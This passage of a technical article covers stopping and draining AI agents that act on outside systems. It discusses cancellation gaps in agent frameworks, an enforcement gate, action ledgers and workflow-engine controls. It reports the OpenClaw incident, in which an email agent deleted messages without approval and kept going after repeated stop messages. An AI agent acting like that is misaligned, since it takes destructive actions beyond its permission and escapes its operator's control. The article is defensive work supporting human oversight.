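Temporal avoids repeating actions on resume by recording the result of each *activity*, its term for a unit of work that interacts with external systems. In Khan's test, an activity took effect before an approval pause. Khan then shut down the worker and had a new one replay the whole history. The action happened only once because Temporal returned the recorded result instead of running the activity again.

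The other failures remained. An activity on a parallel branch took effect while the workflow's status was "awaiting decision". Khan does not count this as contradicting Temporal's documentation, which never suggests that pausing one branch pauses the others. An activity that ran past its time limit also took effect after Temporal had reported the timeout.

Temporal delivers cancellations to a running activity through *heartbeats*, regular signals the activity sends to the Temporal server to show that it is still running. An activity that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and took no further action, but one without them finished its action after the caller had seen the run cancelled. Developers can fix this by adding heartbeats, but they have to do so for each activity.

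Protection against repeated payments is a good reason to choose Temporal for a new agent that moves money. Moving an existing agent to Temporal means rewriting how it runs its steps, and the operator still needs another way to hold back parallel actions.

### What has changed since July 2026

LangGraph 1.2.20, released on 5 November 2026, improved approval handling by giving each approval question its own identifier and adding a strict mode that rejects out-of-date answers, according to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Khan had pointed out that a node with two open questions ran again after a single answer because LangGraph did not store an identifier for each question. The notes for versions 1.2.20 to 1.2.24 list no change that would hold back other actions in the same step.

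The separate LangChain package can now pause once for each tool call that needs approval, instead of asking about all of them in one batch. LangChain recommends this for new agents and plans to make it the default. Pausing for each call makes it easier to approve one refund and reject another, but a call that nobody marked as needing approval does not trigger a pause.

LangGraph also has a drain function, which was already in version 1.2.0. It lets the current step finish, saves the run and then stops. An operator who uses it should expect every action in the current step to go ahead.

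*Airlock* compared later versions of several frameworks in November 2026, using their documentation and released code, and found much the same limits. Version 0.24.0 of the OpenAI Agents SDK still does not stop synchronous tools. CrewAI 1.15.28 has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and the number of iterations. It has a hook that runs the developer's own code before each tool call and can block the call. But some errors in that code let the call go ahead, even if the hook was meant to block it.

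*Airlock* did not repeat Khan's tests, so its comparison cannot show whether a particular cell in the table has changed. The results for LlamaIndex Workflows and Microsoft Agent Framework still describe the July 2026 releases.

Frameworks could at least be clearer about what "cancel" means. Eino, an agent framework from the CloudWeGo project, makes the developer choose whether to cancel immediately, after the current model call, or after the current tool calls, according to the project's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*. Eino then reports to the program whether the cancellation worked, whether Eino had to escalate to an immediate one, or whether the agent had already finished. The last report is useful to an operator, who would otherwise believe the stop had prevented something.

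### Checks to run on any framework

An operator can run these checks without a language model, using a script that makes fixed tool calls and a harmless test service that records every request it receives. The counts should come from the test service, because a framework can report a tool as cancelled while the tool is still running. *Airlock* also scored its experiments from records kept at the destination.

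1. Start two actions in the same step, with approval required for only one. Leave the question unanswered for a minute. If the test service receives the other action, a paused run can still act. Then reject the first action and confirm that it never arrives.
2. Put an action before an approval pause in the same node or step, approve, and count the requests. There should be one. Repeat the test, but restart the program during the pause.
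3. Cancel a run while a tool is waiting to send its request. Use one synchronous tool and one asynchronous tool, and keep watching for longer than the tool would normally take. A late request shows that the tool outlived the cancellation.
4. Do the same with a time limit. Note whether the framework reports the timeout before or after the action, and whether it then tries again.
5. Stop the run at other moments, such as while the model is replying, while an approval is open, and during the wait before a retry. Joshi recommends repeating the open-approval case thirty times, because some faults appear only when two events happen almost together. One of Joshi's own stop tests failed once in ten runs, and Joshi never found the cause.
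6. After a stop, click "approve" on a question that is still on the screen. Nothing should happen.
7. Put events in order by sequence number and not by clock time. Two events in the same millisecond can otherwise make an action that came before the stop look as if it came after.
8. Repeat the checks whenever the framework, the programming language or a tool changes. Rewriting one tool from asynchronous to synchronous code can be enough to make a working cancel button fail.

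## Placing the switch where actions leave the system

An operator whose framework fails these checks needs a switch somewhere else, at one of several points between the model and the outside world. The closer the switch is to the model, the more actions may already have passed it when the operator presses it.

### A message to the model

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop. In February 2026, this failed for Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. Yue had connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and control through chat apps.

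Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more, and her instruction disappeared. The agent started deleting emails. From 6:01 pm, Yue sent three messages from her phone, a minute apart: "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The deletion commands continued. She ran to the computer and killed every process on it, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

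The evidence for this is Yue's own posts and screenshots, and accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The commands in Yue's screenshot target old messages that were not on a keep list, so the agent probably did not delete the entire inbox.

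Her messages probably failed because OpenClaw did not recognise them as commands. It aborts a run when a whole message matches a phrase on a fixed list, and by default it passes other messages to the model. OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list in version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, includes all three of her messages but not "stop deleting my email", which would still go to the model. According to OpenClaw's queue documentation, the model by default receives such a message only after the current turn's tool calls finish.

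Messaging the model to stop therefore does not block any calls in the current turn, anything the model later decides to do anyway, or anything already in a queue. In the refund batch, all 310 waiting refunds would still go out, because no model reads them between the queue and the payment company.

Yue's original instruction, "Don't act until I tell you", had the same weakness as her stop messages. It was only text in the model's conversation, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

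### A flag that the workers check

A stop flag is a stored value, such as "halted", that the agent or its workers read before they act. Ordinary code can reliably stop when the flag is set, but a model might not. The flag doesn't stop calls that have already started, workers that never check it, or anything workers send before they read the new value.

This last group is easy to estimate:

actions sent after the order = rate × delay

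Reading a shared flag before every refund takes time, so workers often keep a copy and refresh it every few seconds. If the stop order takes 4 seconds to reach the shop's workers, they send 20 more refunds at 5 per second, worth 1,600 euros. The total is then 710 refunds instead of the 690 in the worked example, which assumes that the gate applies the order at once.

The delay may differ between workers. If each refreshes its copy every 4 seconds on its own schedule, the delay averages 2 seconds and about 10 refunds go out. The shop should still plan for 20, since the workers might all have refreshed just before the order to stop.

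The formula can also be used to find the longest acceptable delay. The batch pays out 400 euros a second, so if a shop can accept 1,000 euros of refunds after a stop order, the flag must take effect within 2.5 seconds. If the shop can't make the flag faster, it can slow the agent. At 2 refunds a second, only 8 refunds, or 640 euros, go out during the flag's 4-second delay, but the batch takes 500 seconds instead of 200.

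The time a person takes to give the order usually matters more than the time the order takes to spread. Yue asked the agent her first question at 6:00 and sent her last message at 6:03. At the shop's rate, about three minutes is enough for 900 refunds.

A worker that cannot read the flag should stop. If it keeps using its old copy, a network fault during an incident delays the halt for as long as the fault lasts, and the halt may never reach the worker.

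### Access to the model

Several commercial kill switches cut an agent off from its model, so that it cannot propose anything new. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) introduced one in November as a quick control over model access and a foundation for containing agents more broadly. Cutting off the model works well against an agent that needs a new reply from it for each step, such as one looping through paid searches.

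Stopping the model doesn't stop actions it has already proposed. The model finished its part of the refund batch before the first payment, so the workers would still pay all 310 waiting refunds.

The integration company MuleSoft sells a switch of this kind. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the switch blocks an agent's identity at the model proxies, which are servers that relay requests to models. The operator has to apply the blocking policy to each proxy separately, and the agent can still use any proxy that lacks the policy. MuleSoft claims in its launch post that a block makes cached instructions and automated retries "completely inert". That can be true only of retries that need a proxy, and a worker that holds a queue entry and a payment credential doesn't need one.

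Another MuleSoft post describes a switch that revokes the agent's tokens and blocks its credentials, but the documentation describes only the block at the proxies. A customer can check whether the switch also disables credentials by stopping a test agent and then using its credential directly on a harmless service.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training and evaluation runs. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. Output also stops if the system itself goes down, so models don't keep running unsupervised.

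This is a sensible place for the switch if a laboratory wants a model under study to stop working altogether. It would be too slow for the shop, even if the agent needed new output for each refund, because at 5 refunds a second the agent could issue 175 refunds, worth 14,000 euros, in 35 seconds.

### The process and the kernel

Killing the processes worked for Yue, whose agent ran on a computer within reach. In the shop's system, the workers would keep making payments after the agent's process was killed. Killing the workers too would stop the payments only until something restarted the workers, which would then resume processing the queue.

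A gentler method is to have the kernel, the core of the operating system, refuse a process's network connections while letting the process run. One of Khan's mechanisms checks the destination whenever a process tries to open a connection. This rule doesn't affect connections that are already open, and payment workers often keep theirs open to save time, so it has to be in place before the workers start. If an operator adds it during an incident, the refunds may continue.

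### Credentials

A worker needs a credential to pay a refund, so taking the credential away should stop it. How quickly the worker stops depends on how the receiving service checks credentials.

Many systems issue *tokens*, temporary passes that a service accepts until they expire. Okta, which manages identities for companies, describes its kill switch for agents as three manual steps, in which an administrator deactivates the agent's record, its linked application and the server that authorises it. After that, the agent can't get new tokens, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire or somebody revokes them. If the shop's workers held a token valid for another hour, they would still empty the queue in 62 seconds.

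Revoking the tokens helps if the service checks for revocation. According to Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*, revoking a client makes its existing tokens fail the next time the system validates them. If the system validates tokens at every request, no further request succeeds, but if it caches a successful check for five minutes, requests can succeed for up to five minutes after revocation.

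Revoking a credential can also stop healthy agents that share it, or leave the faulty agent running with a second one. Each agent should have its own credential.

### What each switch lets through

The last column counts the refunds that the shop's workers would send after the order at 138 seconds. The ten refunds already in flight may succeed in every case.

| Place of the switch | What still gets through | Further refunds |
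|---|---|---|
| Message to the model | The current turn's calls, queued work, anything the model does anyway | 310 |
| Flag with a 4-second delay | Calls already started, workers that don't check, anything sent during the delay | 20 |
| Access to the model | Every action already proposed | 310 |
| The agent's process | Queued work and anything on other machines | 310 |
| Every worker's process | Requests already sent | 0, but up to 310 if the workers restart |
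| Credential, with a token valid for an hour | Everything until the token expires | 310 |
| Credential that the receiver checks at every request | Requests already accepted, actions that use another credential | 0 |
| Gate before every action | Actions already released, anything that bypasses the gate | 0 |

Revoking a credential can stop actions as completely as a gate does, but it also leaves the shop unable to ask the payment company what happened. A gate leaves the credential working. The operator can still use the other switches alongside the gate. For example, blocking the model saves the cost of generating proposals that the gate would refuse.

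### How a gate decides

Some products already put a switch in the path of tool calls. MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes a single toggle that rejects every tool call passing through the company's gateway. Agents with an open session fail on their next request, with no grace period. The toggle cuts off the whole organisation at once, including people who use the same tools.

The gate needs to check actions late as well as reliably. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) intercepts the model's reply and checks each tool call before the framework runs it. This is too early for the refund batch, because any calls it allowed while the agent was filling the queue would already be past the gate when the operator gave the order. The gate has to be between the worker and the payment company.

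SoundGate, which Khan built to repair the framework failures described above, sits where actions leave the system. A worker submits each action to SoundGate and sends it to the external system only if SoundGate returns "release". Each submission includes the run, a key that names the action, and a mark that shows whether the action needs a person's approval. For one refund, the run might be "batch-7", the key "refund:order-4711" and the mark "no".

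The gate keeps four records: the runs an operator has halted, the actions it has released, the actions a person has rejected, and the actions that are waiting for a decision. For each submission, it works through these steps and stops at the first that applies:

1. If the run is on the halted list, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released this run and key, refuse the action as a duplicate.
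3. If a person has rejected this run and key, refuse it again.
4. If the action needs approval, put it on the waiting list and answer "held".
5. Otherwise, record the run and key as released and answer "release".

The halt check comes first so that it overrides everything else. If a worker wakes up ten minutes after a halt and submits an old refund, the request is refused, even if the refund was valid. The duplicate check comes before approval so that a person who has already approved a refund isn't asked to approve it again after a retry. A second approval could pay the customer twice.

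The gate records the release before it responds. If it responded first and crashed before recording the release, it could release the refund again after restarting.

The gate makes a similar check when a person approves a waiting action, and releases the action only if nobody has halted the run in the meantime. Halting a run also removes its waiting actions from the list, so an "approve" button still on somebody's screen does nothing. Each decision must carry a code computed from a secret key, so a program that can reach the gate still cannot forge an approval.

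These five steps follow Khan's printed algorithm, which lacks a safeguard that Khan later added to the code. If a refund is waiting for approval and the worker resubmits it marked as not needing approval, none of the first four steps catches it, so the gate releases it. The old entry is still on the waiting list, so a later approval releases the refund a second time. In the corrected code, a waiting action stays waiting, however often a worker submits it. Anyone writing a gate from the printed version should add this check.

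SoundGate handles one request at a time, so every refund comes either before the halt or after it. The operator therefore gets an exact list of what the gate released before the halt, and the refunds on that list with no recorded outcome are the ones to drain.

A hold applies only to the submitted action, so one branch of an agent can keep reading a database while another waits for permission to send an email. AEGIS instead pauses the whole agent while a call waits for review. This is safer in one respect, because an agent that keeps reading and planning during a hold may base its plans on information that the decision will change.

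### Why the gate identifies an action by run and key

Using the run and the key together keeps runs from interfering with each other. With the key alone, if a person rejected "refund:order-4711" in a test run, the gate would also refuse the real refund for that order in a later run. Two runs waiting for approval under the same key would also overwrite each other's entry.

The shop still has to choose keys well. A key based on the order number stays the same when a framework repeats a step, so the gate can detect the repeat. If the framework generates a new key each time, the gate misses the repeat and the customer may get a second refund. A key computed from the refund's details also stays the same, but if a customer is owed two separate refunds of 80 euros and both have the same details, the gate blocks the second one.

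Including the run has a disadvantage after a halt. SoundGate has no command for lifting a halt, so the shop has to continue the batch under a new run name, and the gate treats every action in the new run as new. If somebody resubmitted all 1,000 refunds as "batch-8", the gate would release all of them, including the 690 refunds, worth 55,200 euros, that the workers had already sent. The shop needs protection against repeats that does not depend on the run, such as an idempotency key based on the order number at the payment company.

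SoundGate also can halt only individual runs. It has no list of halted tools, customers or credentials, so it cannot carry out several of the stops recommended earlier, such as blocking all outgoing payments. The operator would have to halt each run separately, and any run started afterwards could still make payments. The same applies to sub-agents that submit under their own run names. Adding more lists to the first step is simple, but Khan's proofs do not cover the modified gate.

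### When the gate is unreachable, and what it costs

If a worker cannot reach the gate, it must not send the action. Otherwise, a crashed gate would let every action through, possibly in the middle of an incident. But this rule also means that a fault in the gate stops every payment. That is acceptable for refunds, but it might not be for an agent that sends urgent medical alerts.

SoundGate can write each release and halt to disk before it responds, and after a crash it reads this log back before accepting anything. If the middle of the log is damaged, the gate stays closed until somebody repairs the log, because the damaged part may have contained a halt.

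Khan measured how much time the gate adds to each action. The decision itself takes less than a microsecond. Requesting it over a local connection takes about 53 microseconds at the median, and writing to disk first raises this to between 7 and 11 milliseconds. AEGIS, which also scans the contents of each call, adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

The added delay is tiny for the shop. A refund takes 2 seconds, so an extra 10 milliseconds lengthens each call by half a percent, and the batch finishes in about 201 seconds instead of 200. The version that writes to disk also has more than enough capacity, since it handled about 12,000 actions a second with 128 clients connected and the shop needs only 5 a second.

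The shop could survive the loss of one machine by running three copies of the gate that agree on each release. This took 21.5 milliseconds per action in Khan's test, which simulated a 10-millisecond round-trip network delay. A payment system can tolerate that delay more easily than an outage.

### Making every action pass the gate

All of this holds only if every external action goes through the gate, a condition security engineers call *complete mediation*. A single tool that contacts the payment company directly breaks it, and the gate's records will show nothing wrong.

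The usual way to meet the condition is to put a small piece of code, a *wrapper*, around each tool. The wrapper submits each call to the gate and runs the tool only after the gate releases the call. Khan's Python wrapper is 22 lines long and works with several frameworks. Finding every tool that needs a wrapper is the hard part. Khan supplies a program that searches the code for unwrapped calls, but it can't detect calls assembled at runtime or calls inside third-party libraries. AEGIS has a similar gap, because calls made outside the software it monitors bypass it.

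Network rules can close this gap. In one of Khan's two methods, the worker runs in an isolated network where it can reach only the gate. In the other, the worker stays on the normal network, but the kernel checks the destination of each new connection and allows only the gate's address. In both cases, an unwrapped tool that tries to contact the payment company gets a network error.

If a developer forgets a wrapper, network rules make the tool fail the first time anybody uses it, so the developer has to fix it. Without those rules, the tool works and nobody notices the mistake until a halt fails.

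However, the rules also block refunds that SoundGate has permitted. SoundGate only gives permission, so the worker has to send the refund itself, but it can't reach the payment company. Khan's isolated tests avoided this problem because they didn't need any outside service. A shop would need a separate sender on the far side of the gate that accepts only released refunds and passes them on. Adding the payment company to the worker's permitted addresses instead would let an unwrapped tool bypass the gate again.

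The sender can also hold the payment credential, so that the workers never have it. A worker that got around the network rules still couldn't pay.

Network rules don't cover everything that can cause an external action. For example, if a worker writes a payment file to a shared folder that another program uploads to the bank every night, money will move even though the worker hasn't used the network. Khan closes such routes with more kernel rules, which stop the worker from writing to files outside its own folder or communicating directly with other local programs. All these mechanisms are for Linux, and on other systems the shop would have to find equivalents or rely on the wrappers.

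### Where the gate fails

The gate cannot recall an action it has released. If it releases a refund at 137.9 seconds and the operator halts the run at 138 seconds, the worker can still send the refund at 138.1 seconds, even though the gate has worked as designed.

Normally, the gap between release and sending is a few milliseconds, so this affects few actions. But a worker can freeze, for example because its machine runs out of memory, and resume five minutes later when it still has permission to send. The shop can limit the damage by giving each release an expiry time of, say, two seconds and having the sender reject older ones. If the sender freezes after checking the time, it can still send the refund late, and only a fence at the payment company could stop it.

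A worker can also die between the release and the sending:

1. The worker submits the refund, and the gate records it as released.
2. The worker crashes before sending it.
3. A new worker takes over and submits the same refund.
4. The gate finds the run and key on its list and refuses the refund as a duplicate.

The customer never gets the money, because the gate records its permission before the worker acts and has no record of whether anyone used it. The same thing happens if the gate writes the release to disk and crashes before its answer reaches the worker. When the worker tries again, the gate refuses, although the worker never received permission.

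Khan accepts this because the alternative is worse for most payments. A gate that released the refund again after a crash would sometimes pay twice, and customers are more likely to report a missing 80-euro refund than a duplicate one. The choice may be wrong for other actions. For example, an order to withdraw a dismissed employee's access to a database can be sent twice without harm, but never sending it could be serious.

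The shop should therefore take "duplicate" to mean only that the gate gave permission once before, not that the refund was paid. If the ledger holds no reply for that refund, its outcome is unknown, and somebody has to ask the payment company. Each worker can have at most one refund with an unknown outcome at a time, so if all ten workers failed at once, the shop would have up to ten refunds to check.

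Some actions take effect in more than one step. A card payment may begin with an authorisation, which reserves the customer's money, and end with a capture, which takes it. The gate treats these as two actions. If a halt comes between them, the gate blocks the capture, but the reservation stays on the customer's card until somebody releases it.

A single call can also have many effects. The mass mailing described earlier passes through the gate as one call, so a later halt cannot stop the remaining messages. If the agent had to send the mailing as 500 consecutive calls of 100 messages, each call would take a second and the gate would check every one. After a halt, at most the 100 messages in the current call would still go out.

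## Draining the actions already in flight

At 138 seconds, the gate stops the shop's workers from sending more refunds, but ten refunds it released earlier still have no recorded outcome. To drain the run, the operator needs a recorded status for each one.

### The steps of a drain

1. Close the gate for the run and its sub-agents.
2. List every action that the gate has released and that has no final outcome in the action ledger.
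3. Let short actions finish.
4. Ask for long actions to be cancelled if they are still doing harm, and keep listening for their results.
5. Wait until a deadline chosen in advance.
6. Record every action that is still open as unknown, and name a person who must find out what happened to it.

The gate has to close before anyone makes the list. If the operator made the list first and closed the gate a second later, five more refunds would go out that weren't on the list.

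The refunds are short actions, so the shop lets them finish. The mass mailing described earlier is long, so the operator should request its cancellation.

The deadline should come after the last call could time out. Suppose each worker times out a call after 10 seconds. The last refund went out just before 138 seconds, so by 148 seconds every worker has either a reply or a timeout. The shop might set the deadline at 150 seconds to leave time for the last ledger entries. A deadline of 139 seconds would be too early, because the shop would record about five refunds as unknown just before their replies arrived.

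In the shop's case, eight replies arrive by 140 seconds. Seven confirm the refund, and one is a refusal because the customer has closed the card account. The other two replies never come. At the deadline, the shop's position is:

| Position at 150 seconds | Refunds | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | 687 | €54,960 |
| Failed | 1 | €80 |
| Unknown | 2 | €160 |
| Queued | 310 | €24,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | €80,000 |

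The shop has paid out between 54,960 and 55,120 euros. The range was 800 euros wide at the halt and is now 160. Waiting longer probably won't narrow it further, so somebody has to ask the payment company about the last two refunds.

### When a run counts as drained

An operator could call a run drained when no worker is busy, when every call has returned, or when every action has a recorded status and each action marked unknown has an owner. The choice of definition matters a great deal after a timeout, but hardly at all if every reply arrives.

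At 148 seconds, the last call from the shop's workers has timed out. No worker is busy, so a screen that counts busy workers shows a drained run. Every call has also returned, because a timeout error counts as a return in the worker's code. But the payment company may still be processing the two refunds and could pay them at 149 seconds. An operator who relied on either sign would close the incident with 160 euros unaccounted for.

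If a worker crashes, the count of busy workers falls as if the worker had finished. Its call never returns, so an operator who waits for every call to return will wait forever.

Requiring a recorded status works in both cases. The two refunds count as drained once the ledger lists them as unknown and somebody is assigned to resolve them. This definition doesn't depend on the payment company responding, so the drain always ends, and it leaves a list of what remains to be done. The owner should be a named person with a deadline for reporting back, since an unknown entry assigned to "the payments team" can easily sit unresolved for months.

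A timeout must never go into the ledger as a failure, because staff and software both treat a failed refund as safe to send again. If the shop recorded its two timeouts as failures but both refunds had gone through, sending them again would pay those customers another 160 euros. Even if nobody sent them again, the shop's books would be wrong by 160 euros, and two customers might be told that a refund they had already received had failed.

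Some error replies, like timeouts, don't show whether an action took effect. A payment company's server can commit a refund and then hit a fault while preparing the response, so the worker receives a general server error for a refund that succeeded. Marking an action "failed" is justified only by a reply that rules out the effect, such as a refusal because the card account is closed.

### The states of a ledger entry

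A ledger needs five states to support this:

- *Prepared*: the gate has released the action, and the worker is getting ready to send it.
- *Sent*: the worker may have sent the action.
- *Committed*: there is reliable evidence that the action took effect.
- *Failed*: there is reliable evidence that the action did not take effect and no longer can.
- *Unknown*: the sender has stopped waiting and has neither kind of evidence.

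The worker creates the entry once the gate has released the action, so the 310 refunds in the queue have no entries yet.

| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared | Sent | Immediately before the worker sends the request |
| Prepared | Failed | Somebody establishes that the worker never sent it |
| Sent | Committed | A reply confirms the action |
| Sent | Failed | A reply rules the action out |
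| Sent | Unknown | A timeout, a lost connection, a crash or the drain deadline |
| Unknown | Committed | A late reply or an inquiry confirms the action |
| Unknown | Failed | An inquiry rules the action out, now and later |

The ledger should reject every other transition. An action must never return to "prepared", because a worker might then send it again. "Committed" and "failed" are final. If the shop later charges a customer to recover a wrong refund, the charge gets its own entry.

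The worker has to write "sent" in the ledger before it sends the request. If it sent the request first and crashed before writing the entry, the ledger would list a refund as prepared when the customer already had the money. Writing first leaves a smaller problem. If the worker crashes after writing but before sending, the ledger has a "sent" entry for a refund that never went out, and somebody has to look it up.

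After a crash, a restarting system should treat "sent" entries differently from those in the other early state. It should move each "sent" entry to "unknown" and not send the action again. Suppose the shop's system crashed at 139 seconds, when half of the ten replies had arrived. On restart, the system would find five entries in "sent" and mark them "unknown". If a worker on another machine had survived and still received a reply, the ledger would accept it and move that entry to its final state.

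A "prepared" entry looks easier, since the worker had not started sending. The restart can mark it as failed without an inquiry by the shop. Because the entry shows that the customer has not been paid, it also resolves a problem with the gate described earlier, which refuses a second refund request as a duplicate even if the first worker died before sending it.

The worker may be frozen rather than dead, and it could resume and send the refund after the restart has marked it as failed. The ledger can prevent this by changing an entry to "sent" only if the entry is still "prepared" at that instant. When the resumed worker tries to make that change, it is rejected because the entry is now "failed", and the worker must not send the refund.

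### Keeping the permission for an unknown action spent

Agents often act under a limit, such as a single approved payment or a total budget. If an action definitely failed, the agent can get back the part of the limit that the action used. But if the outcome is unknown, restoring that part would let the agent repeat an action that may have taken effect.

Suppose the shop gave the batch a budget of 80,000 euros. After the drain, the 687 confirmed refunds and 2 unknown ones count as 55,120 euros spent, which leaves 24,880. That covers the 310 refunds in the queue and the one that failed. If the shop returned the 160 euros for the two unknown refunds to the budget and both had gone through, the agent could pay out 80,160 euros in total.

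Two recent designs for running agents follow this rule. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a layer of software between an agent and the outside services it uses. Before contacting a service, the software writes a durable record of the intended action and reserves the permission and the most resources the action could use. It does this in one database transaction, so a crash cannot leave a reservation without a record. It checks the permission again immediately before sending the action, and then classifies the outcome as committed, failed or unknown.

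If the software can certify that sending never started, it releases the reservation. If the outcome is unknown, the permission stays used up and the software counts the full reserved amount as used unless it has a better measurement. These budgets cover resources such as model tokens, data volume and processing time. They don't cover money, but a budget in euros could work the same way.

Zhang writes that a missing response, a timeout or the death of a process "never constitutes evidence of non-execution". On restart, the software may request a receipt from a service if the service's connector supports this, but it never repeats the call on its own. A long-running task with an unresolved action enters a "needs attention" state and does not continue automatically.

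During recovery, Agent libOS works out what happened to unfinished actions before it clears old reservations, and it resumes tasks only after both steps. A system that cleared the reservations first could lose the link between a permission and the action that may have used it.

Zhang tested the restart by crashing worker processes at six points in the sequence, while a separate record counted the actions the outside service received. In all six cases, the service received each action no more than once, and any unresolved work ended up in "needs attention". The tests used a local stand-in for the service, so they show that the recovery logic works but not how a real payment company would behave.

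*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an agent a single-use allowance, which is a signed grant for one exact action, such as taking a particular server out of service. A gateway marks the allowance as used in a shared database before contacting the server. If the response is lost, the allowance stays used.

In one test, the target made the change and then returned a server error. The gateway recorded the outcome as unknown. When the agent retried under a new request identifier, the gateway refused, so the target received only one request. In another test, 32 simultaneous calls with the same grant produced one change and 31 refusals.

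He and Yu also identify five moments when a crash would leave the gateway's records incomplete, from just after the gateway has used up the allowance to just before it saves the result. They found these by reading the code, did not test them with real crashes, and leave repairing the stranded records to future work. Their tests ran on one computer with a simulated target.

The designs differ when an action was definitely never sent. Agent libOS can return the permission, while KedgeFlow still counts it as used and requires a fresh approval. That approval takes somebody a little time, but KedgeFlow's rule is safer if the evidence that the action was never sent turns out to be wrong. For example, He and Yu note that a record of "not yet sent" proves little while a live process could still send the request. For 80-euro refunds, I expect most shops would prefer to have the permission returned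 automatically, provided the ledger blocks a late sender as described above.

### What the stop controls in workflow engines do

Step 4 of the drain and any later cleanup usually go through the controls of the software that runs the agent. The same control name can mean different things from one system to another. Temporal, the durable workflow engine that Khan tested, has pause, cancel and terminate, while Restate, another such engine, has pause, cancel and kill.

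Pausing a Temporal workflow comes closest to the first half of a drain. According to Temporal's *Workflow Pause*, the engine starts no new steps and no retries, but calls already under way continue and the engine records their results. An operator should know its limits before relying on it:

- Temporal has no indicator that the calls under way have finished, so the operator has to check the ledger.
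- The pause covers one workflow and not its child workflows. If the agent's sub-agents run as child workflows, they carry on.
- A cancel request sent to a paused workflow takes effect only after somebody lifts the pause. A terminate request works at once.
- Somebody has to enable the feature beforehand.

Cancelling a Temporal workflow requests an orderly finish and lets its cleanup code run. Temporal's *Cancellation* compares terminating a workflow to killing a process, because the workflow's code cannot react. Neither reliably stops a call that a worker is already making, because the worker receives the request only through heartbeats. For the same controls on a single activity, Temporal's *Activity Operations* warns that a successful response means "the request was accepted, not that the Activity stopped". Pausing or resetting an activity leaves no permanent record, so the operator should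 note the time and reason elsewhere.

Even a worker that receives the cancellation request may not pass it on to the processes it started. In *How Do I Terminate All Tasks in an Activity?*, a thread on Temporal's forum, a user cancelled an activity that had started a script on another machine, and the script kept running. According to the reply, Temporal can only notify the activity's code, and that code has to stop the script.

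In Restate, a cancellation reaches the code the next time it waits for a result. Cancellation starts with the innermost calls and works outwards, and each level can run compensation code. Restate's *Managing invocations* says the command may return before the cancellation is complete and, in rare cases, may have no effect, so the operator may need to repeat it. Killing stops all the calls immediately and skips the compensation. Neither control affects one-way or delayed calls, which the code sends without waiting for an answer. If an agent had scheduled a refund for an hour later as a delayed call, Restate would still run it after a kill.

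Restate can pause an execution and later resume it from the same place. One command can pause every execution of a service, which makes it quicker than Temporal's pause when a fault affects many runs. *A remote control for your agents* (Restate, 2026) shows the command used for planned database maintenance.

| Control | Cleanup or compensation code | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal pause | Does not run | Calls under way finish; child workflows continue |
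| Temporal cancel | Runs | Calls without heartbeats finish; cleanup may start new actions |
| Temporal terminate | Does not run | Calls without heartbeats finish |
| Restate cancel | Runs | One-way and delayed calls run; compensation may start new actions |
| Restate kill | Does not run | One-way and delayed calls run; calls to other services may be left half done |

Compensation code needs particular care because it can make new payments when a run is cancelled. If the shop's developers had written code that reverses a refund by charging the customer, cancelling the run could start hundreds of charges. With the gate closed, those charges fail, which is usually what the operator wants during an incident. A person can decide later which refunds to reverse.

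The safest sequence for the refund batch is to close the gate, pause the workflow, wait for the ledger to fill in, and only then cancel or terminate whatever remains.

### What a cancellation promises in the Model Context Protocol

As described earlier, a client that cancels a call under the Model Context Protocol may not receive the reply. The July 2026 revision makes it easy to cancel by accident. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) requires a server to treat a closed HTTP connection as a cancellation, so killing a worker also cancels its call. The same page recommends that a client cancel a request and stop waiting when its time limit expires, so the client can miss the reply to a slow refund even if nobody has used the kill switch.

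The revision also removed the ability to resume a broken connection. According to the list of changes in the Model Context Protocol (2026), a client that loses the connection must send the request again under a new identifier. Repeating a search is harmless, but the server may treat a repeated refund request as a new one. During a drain, the client should mark the action as unknown and not resend the request.

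*Tasks*, an official extension of the protocol, suits slow actions better. The server answers a call with a task identifier, which the client uses to poll for the status at intervals the server can suggest. The client can continue polling after a crash if it has saved the identifier. The redesigned extension no longer has a command for listing tasks, so a client that never received the identifier cannot find the task that way.

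In Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension, cancelling a task is only a request. The server must acknowledge it but need not stop the work, and the task may still end as completed. The extension allows the client to delete everything it knows about a task after requesting cancellation, but a client that is draining payments should keep that information and keep checking the task until it gets a final status.

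Even the final statuses don't translate directly into ledger states:

| Task status | What it can mean | What to put in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The server is still processing the call | Leave as sent until the deadline |
| Input required | The server is waiting for an answer from the client | Leave as sent, and give no approval during the halt |
| Completed | The tool returned a result, which may be an error | Read the result before deciding |
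| Cancelled | The request ended before completion, perhaps with part of the work done | Unknown, unless the result rules out any effect |
| Failed | A protocol error occurred, or the task's storage time ran out | Unknown |

"Failed" is the most misleading of these statuses. A server may mark a task as failed merely because its storage time has expired, whether or not the customer got the money.

The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, handles this better. It settled its cancellation rules in June 2026. Under its *Request cancellation stabilized* (2026), the side that receives a cancellation can return a partial result or a standard "cancelled" error. An operator could learn from a partial result how many emails in a mass mailing had gone out, but with no response would not know whether any had.

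### A grace period followed by a forced kill

Once a run has drained, the operator may want to shut down its workers. Many companies run such workers on Kubernetes, which starts and stops programs across a group of machines. It manages them in units called *pods*, each holding one or more containers.

When somebody deletes a pod, Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes this sequence:

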